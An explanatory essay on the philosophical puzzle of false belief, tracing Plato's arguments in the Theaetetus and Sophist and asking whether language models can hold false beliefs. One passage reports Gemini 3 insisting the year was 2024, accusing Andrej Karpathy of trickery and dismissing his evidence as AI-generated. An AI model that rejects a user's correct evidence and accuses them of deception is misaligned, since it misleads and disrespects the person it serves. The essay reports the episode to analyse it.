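# The puzzle of false belief, from Plato to language models

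## What a false belief is, and how a language model works

The puzzle of false belief is an old problem in philosophy about how anyone can be wrong. A false belief is about something and gets that same thing wrong, and it is hard to explain how one state of mind can do both. Plato set out the problem in the *Theaetetus*, a dialogue probably from about 369 BC. The problem has come back with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce fluent sentences, some of which are false.

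An ordinary mistake is enough to show the difficulty. Anna is crossing a station concourse when she sees a man by the ticket machines. She takes him for her friend Paul and waves. The man is a stranger, and Paul is at home in bed. (Theaetetus offers nearly the same case in the dialogue, in the translation that Project Gutenberg hosts: he knows Socrates, sees someone unknown to him in the distance, and takes that person for Socrates.)

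For Anna to be wrong about the man by the ticket machines, her thought has to be about him. Otherwise, nothing about him could make it false. Her thought is false because she takes him to be Paul, and he isn't. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (in Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates compares the person in error to a bad archer who shoots beside the mark. The comparison works because an archer can only miss a target he was shooting at.

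A bystander can see where an archer aims and, separately, where the arrow lands. It is much less clear what aims a thought at its object. Suppose it is what Anna knows about the man. Then the more she knows, the harder it is to see how she could take him for somebody else, and the less she knows, the harder it is to see why her thought is about him in particular. Plato turned this into an argument that nobody could ever make Anna's mistake, since she would have to know both men to have them in mind, and knowing them would stop her confusing them. People plainly do make such mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* points out, so some part of the argument must be wrong, but it is hard to say which.

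### Belief, content and reference

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, and the word has that meaning here. This is wider than the everyday use, in which "I believe so" often signals doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that people have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, which most of us believe without ever having thought it over. Anna doesn't need to have said "that's Paul" to herself to believe it. She waved, and she would have been surprised to learn that she was waving at a stranger.

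Anna believes the proposition that the man by the ticket machines is Paul. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Anna believes this one, her sister doubts it, and a friend who owes Paul money may fear that it is true.

A proposition can exist whether or not it is true, so a person with a false belief still believes something. The philosopher David Bostock, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on this point, suggests answering the worry that a false belief is a belief in nothing by saying that people believe propositions and not facts. When Anna wrongly believes that the man is Paul, she believes the proposition that he is Paul, even though there is no such fact.

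The content of a thought, a sentence or an internal state is what it presents as being the case. It can be true or false because it has content. A headache has no content in this sense. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the thing it is about. The name "Paul" refers to Paul, and Anna's "that man" refers to the stranger. Reference can stay the same while content changes. For example, "that man is Paul" and "that man is a stranger" are about the same man but present him differently.

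A state misrepresents a thing when it is about that thing but presents it as different from how it is. Both conditions are necessary, because without the first there is no particular thing for the state to be wrong about, and without the second the state isn't wrong.

A false belief is also a failure. Philosophers often explain this by "direction of fit", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses to sort attitudes into two groups. A belief has to fit the world, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire. If Anna had only hoped that the man was Paul, seeing his face would have disappointed her, but it wouldn't have shown that she had made a mistake.

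### Ignorance, slips, lies and dragons

Several other things can be mistaken for false belief. Ignorance is the easiest to distinguish. A commuter who walks through the concourse without looking up has no belief about who the man is, and so no false belief. Anna is also ignorant, since she doesn't know that the man is a stranger, but she has settled on an answer. The difference shows in their behaviour. If asked who the man is, the commuter will say "I don't know," while Anna will say "Paul." She will also make plans on that basis and show surprise when she turns out to be wrong. Such behaviour is fallible but normally pretty good evidence of belief.

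In a slip of the tongue, a person with a correct belief says the wrong thing. Suppose Anna knows the man is Paul but calls out "Peter!" She can correct herself as soon as she hears what she has said, without learning anything new about the man. When she mistakes a stranger for Paul, hearing her own words doesn't help, and she needs a better look at him.

A lie also leaves the liar's belief unchanged, since the liar says what she takes to be false. Her statement can therefore be false when her belief is true, or true when her belief is false. Suppose Anna still thinks the stranger is Paul and, to avoid an awkward meeting, tells her sister "I've never seen that man in my life." She means this as a lie, but it happens to be true, and her belief that he is Paul is false. People can also keep quiet about what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite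 in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep the opinion private. A list of what someone has said is therefore poor evidence of what they believe unless there is some reason to think they were sincere.

Thinking about something that does not exist is different from having a false belief. Landau and Keren (2026) note in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that mental states can be about things that are real, possible or imaginary, and a novelist who imagines a dragon isn't in error about anything. A false belief can also be about real things, as in Anna's case, where both the stranger and Paul exist. The two do sometimes occur together. A child who believes that there is a dragon under the bed has a false belief, but it's hard to say whether the belief is about the dragon, which doesn't exist, or the space under the bed, which does. Anna's case is a clearer example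 because she is mistaken even though everything involved is real.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able"), and replaces each token with a number. It then computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Introduction to Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", where "mat" has a probability of 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, with the rest spread over the other tokens. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs again on the longer text. Chatbots produce their answers this way.

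The same program, given the same input, can write "mat" on one occasion and "floor" on another, because it chooses each word by a random draw. This makes it risky to infer a settled opinion from any single answer.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights. Inside the program is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units, where a weight is the strength of a connection between units. There are billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand. Training sets them. In the long first stage, pre-training, the program goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each next token from the tokens before it. For each prediction it incurs a penalty, or loss:

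loss = −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

If the passage about the cat continues with "mat", the loss is −ln(0.41), or about 0.89. If it continues with "sofa", the loss is −ln(0.11), or about 2.21. Training then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower that loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

It's worth being clear about what the loss measures. It compares the prediction with the text, and at no point does it compare the text with the world. A false sentence in the training material pulls on the weights in the same way as a true one. On the other hand, most of that material is by people writing about the world, and a program can't do well at predicting what follows "The capital of France is" without picking up the connection with Paris. Jiang makes both points: prediction forces the model to absorb patterns of knowledge,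 but what it learned is language about the world and not the world itself, "so it can still be wrong." (Whether "wrong" there means that the model is in error, or just that its sentences are, is the thing in dispute.)

Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes a text. They vary with the text, unlike the weights, which stay the same during ordinary use. Activations also carry information from one part of the text to another. In "The animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the activations at "it" draw on those at "animal" through a mechanism called attention.

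Engineers routinely call these internal encodings "representations", which can mislead readers who know the word from philosophy. Landau and Keren explain that in machine learning it usually means an encoding of data that the model can use for some operation. Philosophers have generally asked for more than a state that varies along with some feature of the world. To represent that feature, the state must also play the right kind of role in the system. So an engineer who reports that a model "represents" the year may be right without having shown that the model could misrepresent it.

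After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it for a shorter time on more selected material, for instance to make it follow instructions. This changes the model's weights. A prompt is the text the model receives when it is used, and the output is a continuation of that text, which CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* calls a "completion". A developer can also connect the model to a search tool, which finds documents and adds them to the prompt. These documents can completely change the answer, but neither they nor the rest of the prompt change the weights.

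Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, these "reasoning systems" perform better, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. The model generates the steps token by token, as it does any other text, and they become part of the text from which it generates the answer. This resembles the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes thinking as a conversation that the soul has with itself, and an opinion as what it silently says once it has stopped doubting. But the written steps are also output, so anyone who doubts that a chatbot's answer expresses a belief can have the same doubt about the steps.

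### A false answer about the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released its model Gemini 3 to the public, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told it the date. The model replied that the year was 2024. As BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts, Karpathy offered news articles, images and search results as proof. The model generated text that accused him of trickery, called the evidence AI-generated and listed supposed giveaways in the images. Its pre-training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. The model produced an apology that included the sentence "My internal clock was wrong" after he turned the tool on.

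Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* and Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) report much the same story. All of this coverage appears to come from Karpathy's own account of one conversation. An anecdote like this proves nothing about models in general, though it is a very good example.

The sentence "it is 2024" was false. If Anna had given the same replies as the system, there would be little doubt that she had a false belief about the date. The system didn't behave as if it were merely ignorant, because it gave an answer and stuck to it. The answer doesn't look like a slip either, since the system kept repeating it without correction. It would be a lie only if the model had the right year all along, and nothing in the story suggests that.

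But a 2024 calendar still hanging on an office wall in November 2025 also shows the wrong year, and nobody thinks the calendar is mistaken. It is out of date, and a person who reads it may form a false belief. Perhaps Gemini 3 was a much more elaborate case of the same thing. Its training text came from 2024 and earlier, which makes "2024" a likely continuation. That text presumably also contained many arguments in which one person accuses another of faking evidence. On this reading, Gemini 3 displayed a false sentence and then several more supporting it, and only a reader could have been wrong about the date.

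The apology doesn't settle whether the model had a false belief. Anna changes her mind when she sees the stranger's face, and she will not take him for Paul again tomorrow. When Karpathy switched on the search tool, new text went into the prompt, but the model's weights stayed the same. In a new conversation with the tool off, the model would presumably have output 2024 again. That might mean that the model never had a belief to give up, that it had one that lasted one conversation, or that the old belief was in the weights the whole time and the new text only masked it.

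The press coverage makes the question easy to miss. BusinessGhana's article reports that Gemini 3 "believed the year was still 2024". It also quotes the model's claim to be suffering from "temporal shock", but warns that a language model doesn't experience shock, even if it says it does. Both descriptions rest on the same kind of evidence, sentences that the model generated in a single conversation. The warning may well be right, but then the word "believed" also needs support beyond those sentences. We would need some reason to think that a state in the system, or a pattern in what it did, was about the year and presented it as 2024.

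## Plato's arguments that false belief is impossible

In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates and Theaetetus, a gifted young mathematician, are looking for a definition of knowledge. By the time false belief comes up they have given up the idea that knowledge is perception, and Theaetetus tries again. Judgement in general can't be knowledge, he says in Plato's text, because some judgements are false, but perhaps true judgement is. (The Greek word is *doxa*. Fowler translates it as "opinion", others as "judgement" or "belief", and nothing here turns on the difference.)

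This definition depends on there being false judgements. Nicholas Denyer points out that if no judgement can be false, the word "true" adds nothing, and Theaetetus has only said that knowledge is judgement. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates argued against Protagoras, who held that things are for each person as they seem to that person, so that nobody ever judges falsely. Prokopaki (2023), in *Understanding the Threat of Relativism in the Theaetetus of Plato*, argues that Socrates assumed in that refutation that there are false judgements, and that he isn't entitled to this assumption until he can account for them.

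Socrates accepts that people make mistakes, but he says it has often troubled him that he can't tell what this experience is or how it comes about. Between pages 187 and 200, he and Theaetetus try five times to explain it and fail each time. (Scholars still cite Plato by the page numbers of a Renaissance edition, with letters for the parts of a page.)

### Knowing and not knowing

The argument at 188a–c goes like this:

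1. For any given thing, a person either knows it or does not know it. (Socrates sets aside learning and forgetting, which come in between.)
2. So anyone who makes a judgement makes it about things he knows or things he does not know.
3. Nobody can both know and not know the same thing.
4. Someone who judges falsely takes one thing for another.
5. He cannot take a thing he knows for another thing he knows, because he would then know both and be ignorant of both.
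6. He cannot take a thing he does not know for another thing he does not know. A man who knows neither Socrates nor Theaetetus can't get the idea that Socrates is Theaetetus.
7. He cannot take a thing he knows for a thing he does not know, or the other way round.
8. Therefore nobody judges falsely.

Socrates never states premise 4, but he assumes it in his list of cases, which are all cases of taking one thing for another. He gives no argument for premise 7 either, and Theaetetus just calls such a mistake "a monstrous absurdity". But the reason for premise 6 seems to support premise 7 too. If you don't know a thing, you can't have it in your thoughts, so you can't mistake it for anything or anything for it.

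In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the dialogue, Sophie Grace Chappell summarizes the argument as a dilemma: I can't mistake X for Y unless I know them both, and if I know them both, I won't mistake one for the other.

The argument uses "know" in two ways. In premises 6 and 7, knowing a thing is necessary for thinking about it at all. That looks like a very modest requirement, and Prokopaki suggests that it means only being able to use the thing's name in a judgement. In premise 5, knowing a thing guarantees that you will never mistake it for something else, which sets a very high standard for knowledge. The argument works only if the degree of knowledge needed to think about a thing is also enough to rule out such mistakes. Most of us would say that Anna knows Paul well enough to think about him, but not so well that she could never mistake another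 man for him across a crowded concourse.

Premises 6 and 7 also rule out true judgements about unknown things, which is more than Socrates wants. Prokopaki notices this too. If Anna can't have the stranger in her thoughts because she doesn't know him, she can't correctly judge that the man by the ticket machines is wearing a hat.

### Judging what is not

Socrates then proposes to drop knowing and not knowing and to try being and not being. Perhaps someone judges falsely when he judges what is not. He gets Theaetetus to agree to the following (188c–189b):

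1. To judge falsely is to judge what is not.
2. Whoever sees something sees some one thing, and any one thing is something that is. The same goes for hearing and touching.
3. In the same way, whoever judges judges some one thing, and so something that is.
4. So whoever judges what is not judges nothing.
5. Whoever judges nothing is not judging at all.
6. Therefore nobody can judge what is not, and false judgement must be something else.

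Socrates concludes only that premise 1 was a bad definition, so false judgement may still happen in some other way. Under that definition, though, a person who judges falsely does no more than a person who stays silent or talks gibberish.

Some readers have thought this a sophistry, because "what is not" can mean either what does not exist or what is not so. When Anna mistakes the man by the ticket machines for Paul, both men exist, but it is not so that one is the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Bostock accordingly separates two versions of the argument. In one, the false believer believes what is not "just by itself", and in the other he believes it about one of the things that are. Socrates says that he is ruling out both, but his comparison with seeing fits only the first, because in the second the belief is about something, as Anna's is.

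In his 1990 book on the dialogue, Myles Burnyeat blames the puzzle on the comparison of judging to seeing, which he calls a "scandalous analogy". You either see Paul or you don't, and you can't see him if there is no Paul to see. Touching and naming work the same way. If judging did too, each judgement would be a single, undivided contact with its object, and a false judgement would have no object to contact. The problem disappears if a judgement has parts, because one part can pick out the man while another describes him wrongly. Plato gives roughly this answer in a later dialogue, the *Sophist*.

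Chappell points out that not everyone can give Bostock's reply, that people believe propositions and not facts. Someone who thinks the mind contains only what the senses have put there may be unable to accept propositions, since nobody can see or touch them. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, a modern empiricist, rejected them. So the argument may be stronger against empiricists than it looks, which matters when scholars ask whom Plato was arguing against.

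### Taking one thing for another

Socrates' next suggestion keeps clear of the non-existent altogether. Perhaps false judgement is what Fowler calls "interchanged opinion" and other translators "other-judging". Someone swaps two things in his mind and declares that one existing thing is another existing thing. He always has something real in his thoughts, but he has one thing in place of another and misses what he was aiming at. Theaetetus is delighted, and gives the example of a man who puts "ugly" in place of "beautiful". Such a man, he says, does truly hold a false opinion. (Socrates teases him over "truly false", which he compares with "slowly quick" and "heavily light", and lets it go.)

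The suggestion doesn't survive Socrates' account of thinking as the soul's conversation with itself (189e–190e):

1. To judge falsely is to judge that one thing is another.
2. To judge is to say something to oneself, silently and without doubt.
3. So someone who judges falsely says to himself that the one thing is the other.
4. He has either both things in mind or only one of them.
5. If he has both in mind, he will not say it. Nobody, sane or insane, seriously tells himself that an ox must be a horse, or that two is one.
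6. If he has only one in mind, he cannot say it, because he isn't thinking of the other.
7. Therefore nobody judges falsely in this way.

Premise 5 is surely right about the examples, and Theaetetus agrees that he has never, even in his sleep, told himself that the odd is even. The argument goes wrong at premise 3. "Anna takes a stranger for Paul" is a true description of her mistake, but "stranger" is our word, and she wouldn't use it. She says to herself "that's Paul," not "that stranger is Paul."

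The same goes for Theaetetus's example. A man can think an ugly vase beautiful without telling himself that ugliness is beauty. Similarly, many people would guess that 91 is prime, though it is 7 times 13. They take a composite number for a prime one without ever thinking "this composite number is prime."

On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, the new element in the "other-judging" proposal is that someone swaps one thing for another without noticing. Socrates' argument leaves no room for this, because it proceeds as if anyone with both things in mind would see at once that they were two. If thoughts are always fully explicit, no swap can go unnoticed, and "other-judging" is again what premise 5 of the argument about knowing excluded. Socrates says that if he and Theaetetus find no way out, they will have to submit to the argument and accept many absurdities.

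### The wax tablet

Socrates sees a way out, but it requires taking back something he and Theaetetus had agreed. Perhaps a person can, after all, mistake a thing he doesn't know for a thing he knows. Theaetetus says he suspected this when they made the agreement, because he had himself mistaken a stranger for Socrates.

To allow for such cases, Socrates asks Theaetetus to imagine a block of wax in the soul, a gift from Memory, the mother of the Muses. We hold the wax under our perceptions and thoughts, and they leave imprints in it as a signet ring does. We know and remember a thing as long as its imprint lasts.

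This gives a person two ways of being in touch with something: he can have its imprint, or he can perceive it. Socrates runs through the combinations at a speed that leaves Theaetetus lost. He rules out fourteen and lets three stand, and he explains himself with the help of Theodorus, Theaetetus's teacher, who is sitting with them:

- A person can take something he knows and perceives for something else that he knows and does not perceive. Socrates knows both men, sees only Theaetetus, and fits the imprint of Theodorus to what he sees.
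- A person can take something he perceives and does not know for something he knows. This is what Theaetetus did with the stranger, and what Anna did in the station.
- A person can take something he knows and perceives for something else that he also knows and perceives. Socrates sees both acquaintances far off and indistinctly. In his hurry to recognise them he fits each man's imprint to the sight of the other, like someone who puts his shoes on the wrong feet.

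All three cases require a perception, and the mistake lies in fitting it to the wrong imprint. Socrates can't take Theodorus for Theaetetus if he isn't looking at either man, or if he sees both clearly and fits each perception to its own imprint. He also explains why some people are wrong more often than others. Where the wax is deep, smooth and well kneaded, the imprints are clear and people find the right one quickly. Hard wax takes only shallow imprints, and in soft wax they blur. In some "mean little soul" the imprints are also crowded on top of one another, so the person is slow to match perceptions to them and often gets them wrong.

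The wax tablet is an advance because Anna no longer has to know the stranger to be wrong about him. She sees him, remembers Paul, and takes the man she sees to be Paul. Seeing the stranger is enough for her to think about him, but since seeing a man is not the same as knowing him, she can still be wrong about who he is.

But Socrates is uneasy, and he imagines somebody asking whether we could ever take the number eleven for the number twelve when we are only thinking of them. Theaetetus answers, correctly on the theory, that a man might take eleven things that he sees or touches for twelve, but could never make that mistake about the eleven in his mind. Then Socrates asks him about five and seven. He doesn't mean five men and seven men, he says in Plato's text, but the numbers themselves. Does everyone who adds them up in his head get twelve? By no means, says Theaetetus, who is a mathematician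 and ought to know. Many people say eleven, and with larger numbers they go wrong even more. The theory can't survive this (195e–196c):

1. If the wax theory is right, people judge falsely only by fitting a perception to the wrong imprint.
2. Someone who adds five and seven in his head isn't perceiving any of the numbers. He has only their imprints.
3. Five and seven make twelve. So someone who thinks that they make eleven takes the twelve in his wax for eleven.
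4. He therefore takes one thing he knows for another thing he knows, with no perception involved.
5. The wax theory counts this among the impossible cases, but people do it all the time.
6. Therefore either there is no false judgement, or a person can fail to know what he knows.

Theaetetus finds the choice impossible. The objection shows that the wax theory isn't a general account of error, though it doesn't affect the theory's account of Anna's case. But Socrates moves through premise 3 quickly. The man in the example thinks that the sum of five and seven is eleven. Socrates restates this as the thought that twelve is eleven, which the man would reject as firmly as anyone. The restatement is fair only if thinking of the sum of five and seven is the same as thinking of twelve.

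### The aviary

Socrates now proposes to say what knowing is like, which he calls shameless because the conversation is still a search for what knowledge is. He distinguishes possessing knowledge from having it. A man who has bought a cloak and isn't wearing it possesses the cloak but doesn't have it on. Similarly, a man who has caught wild pigeons and keeps them in an aviary possesses them all even when he has none in his hand, and he can go in and take hold of one whenever he likes.

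In this picture, the soul is an aviary that is empty in childhood. To learn something is to catch a bird and shut it in. To use that knowledge is to hunt for the bird inside the aviary and take it in hand. This answers an old quibble about experts. A trained arithmetician knows all the numbers, yet when he counts things he seems to be trying to find out what he already knows. On the aviary picture, he already possesses the knowledge and is now taking hold of it.

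It also promises to save the man who gets the sum wrong. He possesses the knowledge of twelve throughout, so he never fails to know what he knows. But the birds fly about, and in reaching for one he catches another, a ringdove instead of a pigeon. (Socrates puts the numbers the other way round at this point and has the man catch twelve instead of eleven. The reasoning is the same.)

Almost at once, Socrates sees what he calls a more dreadful disaster coming. The man with the wrong bird is holding genuine knowledge of eleven, and that knowledge causes his mistake. If knowledge can make us ignorant, Socrates says, then ignorance might as well make us know things, and blindness make us see.

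The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the sum slowly, which makes the difficulty easier to see. A man wants to know what five and seven make. The knowledge of eleven and the knowledge of twelve are both birds flying about in his aviary. He reaches in, catches eleven, and believes that five and seven make eleven. The difficulty is in saying which bird he was trying to catch.

Suppose the man was trying to catch twelve but caught eleven. He doesn't yet have a false belief, because he can still look at what he caught, put it back and try again. He has one only if he accepts the bird in his hand as the one he wanted. He would then be taking eleven for twelve while knowing both, which is impossible according to the argument at 188. The aviary was supposed to explain how this mistake happens, but the explanation requires the same mistake to happen inside the aviary.

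If he was instead hunting for eleven, he caught what he wanted and made no mistake in the catch. But the question was about five and seven, so he presumably went after eleven because he already believed that they make eleven. If so, the false belief existed before the hunt, and explaining it requires an earlier hunt, and then one earlier still.

The natural answer is that the man who takes eleven to be the sum of five and seven was looking for whichever number is that sum, not for eleven or twelve as such. Somebody can look for a thing under a description without knowing which thing it is, as a policeman can look for whoever broke a window. This would explain the mistake, because the man can accept eleven as the answer without thinking that twelve is eleven.

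Unfortunately, there is no such bird in the aviary. The sum of five and seven is twelve, and twelve has one bird. To reach for the sum is therefore to reach for twelve, and the man is back where he started. For the natural answer to work, he must be able to think of twelve as the sum of five and seven without thinking of it as twelve, and a bird is only ever in the hand or out of it. (Gottlob Frege, more than two thousand years later, explained such cases by separating a thing from the way someone thinks of it.)

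Socrates could not solve the problem by adding another bird for "the sum of five and seven". The man would then hold that bird in one hand and eleven in the other, but he would not yet have thought anything about them. He might be wondering whether they go together, or denying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar criticism of the whole aviary model, which adds more objects of the kind that caused the trouble, when thinking lies in what someone does with the objects.

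Theaetetus suggests a different repair, in which the aviary may also contain birds of ignorance, and someone who catches a bird of ignorance judges falsely. Socrates says it is hard not to praise him, and the praise is deserved, because the wax block and the aviary had both put only knowledge in the mind, which made it very hard to see where error could come from.

But the suggestion fails (199e–200c). The man who catches a bird of ignorance believes that he is holding knowledge, so he mistakes a piece of ignorance for a piece of knowledge. Socrates can then ask again whether the man knows both birds, only one, or neither, and how he could take one for the other. If we say that he needs further knowledge to tell him which birds are which, we'll have to keep that knowledge in a second aviary or another block of wax, and the same question will come up there. It is also hard to say what a piece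 of ignorance about five and seven could be, other than the belief that they make eleven, which is the false belief we were trying to explain.

Theaetetus has no answer, and Socrates concludes that they were wrong to look for false opinion before they knew what knowledge is. He then rejects the definition of knowledge as true belief on different grounds. A clever lawyer can persuade jurors of the truth about a robbery that none of them saw, and the jurors then have a true belief without knowledge. Socrates and Theaetetus do not return to the problem of false belief in the rest of the dialogue.

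### What Plato was attacking

Scholars disagree about which kinds of false belief the arguments are meant to cover. Most of the examples are mistakes of identity, such as taking one person or number for another. Burnyeat thinks this is deliberate, and that Plato deals with misidentification in the *Theaetetus* and keeps misdescription, such as thinking that a tall man is short, for the *Sophist*. Chappell holds that the passage is about every kind of false judgement. John Ackrill, in a paper from the 1960s, also included both kinds. Prokopaki reports that, on Ackrill's account, Plato treats any judgement as relating its terms to one another. She objects to Burnyeat that the solution in the *Sophist* covers misidentification as well, so Plato had no reason to set it apart.

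The text partly supports both sides. Socrates' conclusions are completely general, and the argument about judging what is not doesn't mention identity, which favours Chappell's reading of what Socrates claims. But the general conclusion of the argument from knowing depends on an unstated premise, that to judge falsely is to take one thing for another. Someone who thinks that a tall man is short doesn't seem to take him for anything else. So even if Plato meant to cover all false judgement, the argument from knowing covers only mistakes of identity, unless someone can show that other false judgements are mistakes of identity too.

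Scholars disagree more sharply about whether Plato believed his own premises. Bostock, John McDowell and others think the puzzle was Plato's own. I. M. Crombie thought Plato failed to see the difference between being acquainted with something and being familiar with it. Chappell replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Plato "would not be much of a philosopher" if he had confused knowing everything about X with knowing enough about X to use its name. On Chappell's reading, the puzzle is Theaetetus's, because he still half assumes that thought is made of simple images left by the senses, each either present or absent. The five failures then show that nobody can build beliefs, which are true or false, from such images. The missing ingredient would be the Forms, the unchanging objects such as Beauty itself that Plato elsewhere treats as what knowledge is about.

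This reading clears Plato of an elementary mistake, and it fits the wax tablet very well. It fits other parts of the passage less well. Socrates, not Theaetetus, introduces the division into known and unknown things, and Socrates says that false opinion has often perplexed him, though he often claims to be perplexed. Chappell also cites the *Philebus*, where Plato discusses false belief with no sign of difficulty. But scholars generally date the *Philebus* later than the *Theaetetus*, and Plato may have found his answer in between. The Forms hardly appear in the *Theaetetus*, and readers who think Plato had moved away from them by this stage, including McDowell, Bostock and Burnyeat, see no reason to bring them in here.

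An exchange that Prokopaki points out in the dialogue's opening pages is better evidence that Plato wasn't just muddled. Theodorus picks out Theaetetus as the middle one of some boys walking towards them. Socrates recognises him as the son of Euphronius but doesn't know his name, while Theodorus knows the name but not whose son he is. So each man knows the boy in one way and not in another. Having written this exchange, Plato was in a position to see what is wrong with dividing everything into the known and the unknown.

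An intermediate position is that Plato had once held the premises and was now showing what was wrong with them. *Plato's Discussion of False Belief in the "Theaetetus"* (1989), a Wisconsin dissertation, argues that Plato is showing that a view of knowledge found in his own earlier dialogues leads to absurdity. John Cooper similarly takes the passage as a step towards abandoning an earlier theory of meaning. This position seems a reasonable compromise, though it depends on how one reads the earlier dialogues.

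### Which premise is at fault

Gail Fine, in a 1979 paper, blames the assumption that knowledge is all or nothing, so that a person either grasps a thing completely or doesn't grasp it at all. If that were so, nobody who could think of a thing could be wrong about it. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article makes a similar claim and cites recent work by Francesco Fronterotta, Franco Trabattoni and others. The knowledge Socrates is after is *epistēmē*, which is absolute and unshakeable, and if the wax and the aviary hold only that, their owner can't make mistakes, though in fact he does. On this interpretation, Plato thinks that only a soul that has left its body can have absolute knowledge, and that living people have something less.

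McDowell's diagnosis draws on Bertrand Russell, who thought early in the twentieth century that we build our judgements out of simple things with which we are directly acquainted. Russell held that we can scarcely make a judgement without knowing what we are judging about, and McDowell finds this plausible. McDowell thinks the mistake is to treat knowing what one is thinking about as knowing the truth about it. Unlike acquaintance, which a person either has or lacks, knowledge of truths can be partial, so someone can know many truths about Paul but not the relevant one, that he is at home in bed.

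The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also locates the fault in the objects of thought, which have no aspects, so there is only one way to think of the twelve-bird. This seems to go deeper than the complaint about all-or-nothing knowledge. Someone who knew twelve partially might know that it comes after eleven and is twice six, but not that it is five and seven. Twelve would then have several aspects, of which he knew only some. If it were as simple as a bird in the aviary, it would have no aspects to know separately, and knowledge of it would be all or nothing. So Fine's premise looks like a consequence of the simplicity of the objects, and rejecting the premise does no good unless one also rejects that simplicity.

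Prokopaki thinks these diagnoses miss what puzzled Socrates. They explain the error of a man who doesn't know that five and seven make twelve, but a man who knows this perfectly well may still answer eleven on occasion, and they don't explain why his knowledge fails to inform his judgement. In her view, Socrates and Theaetetus can't explain this either, because they treat a judgement as the output of something stored in the head. If the store contains only knowledge, every judgement it produces should be true. She proposes thinking of judging as an attempt to reach the truth, which can fail like any other attempt.

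Prokopaki is right that ignorance doesn't explain the bad afternoon. But the hunter in the aviary is already attempting to catch something, and that explanation failed because nobody could specify his target in a way that let him miss it without noticing. Anyone who treats judgement as aiming must still explain what fixes the target when the thinker doesn't fully know it. Prokopaki accepts something similar, since she holds that nobody can explain how people come to judge falsely without first being clear about how a true and a false judgement can be about the same thing.

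## The view that a false belief says something untrue of a real thing

Plato came back to "judging what is not" in the *Sophist*, where Theaetetus and a visitor from Elea want to define a sophist as someone who says false things and so gives other people false beliefs. The sophist can defend himself by applying the old argument to speech and claiming that whoever says what is not says nothing, so nobody, including a sophist, speaks falsely.

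Crivelli (2012), in *Plato's Account of Falsehood*, reconstructs the Visitor's reply in detail. The Visitor needs to explain "is not" so that what is not can still exist, and to show that a speaker deals with more than one thing at a time.

### "Is not" as "is different from"

People tend to hear a negation as pointing to the opposite extreme. If you tell a man that he isn't handsome, he will probably hear that he is ugly. By the same habit, "what is not" sounds like the extreme opposite of what is, which would be nothing at all. The Visitor replies that "not" signifies only difference. In Crivelli's formulation:

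x is not F just if x is different from everything that is F.

Socrates isn't a poet, because he is different from Homer, Sappho and every other poet. It doesn't follow that there is no Socrates.

The Visitor then turns to statements. A string of names, such as "lion stag horse", is not a statement, and neither is a string of verbs. The shortest statement combines a name with a verb, as in "man understands". The speaker uses the name to pick out a thing and the verb to say something about it. Crivelli compares this to playing the violin, where the player uses the violin and the bow in a single act, each in its own way, without making a third object out of the two.

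In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates compared judging to seeing and assumed that whoever judges judges some one thing. If "Theaetetus flies" were about a single thing, it would presumably be the flying Theaetetus, who does not exist. The Visitor's account undoes the comparison because the speaker deals with two things, Theaetetus and flying. Both exist, since birds fly, and the speaker's mistake is to attribute flying to Theaetetus.

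### "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus flies"

These are the Visitor's examples in Plato's *Sophist* (again in Fowler's 1921 translation). Theaetetus agrees that both statements are about him, and that one is true and the other false. The Visitor explains that the false one states things "other than the facts". It isn't obvious which facts, or how many, these things must differ from.

Suppose, for simplicity, that Theaetetus has only four attributes, which Plato would call "kinds": he is sitting, breathing, talking and human. There are three candidate rules for when a statement about him is false.

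| The statement is false just if its attribute is … | "sits" | "breathes" | "flies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| different from at least one of his attributes | false | false | false |
| different from all of his attributes | true | true | false |
| incompatible with at least one of his attributes | true | true | false |

"Different from at least one" does not work as a definition. If Theaetetus is both sitting and breathing, "Theaetetus sits" would be false because sitting is different from breathing, and "Theaetetus breathes" would be false for the same reason. Every statement attributing something to a person with two or more attributes would be false. Some interpreters have suggested that Plato wasn't giving a definition here, and only meant that we can turn a true statement into a false one by putting in a different verb. Crivelli answers that the same procedure turns "Theaetetus is sitting"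 into "Theaetetus is breathing", which is also true.

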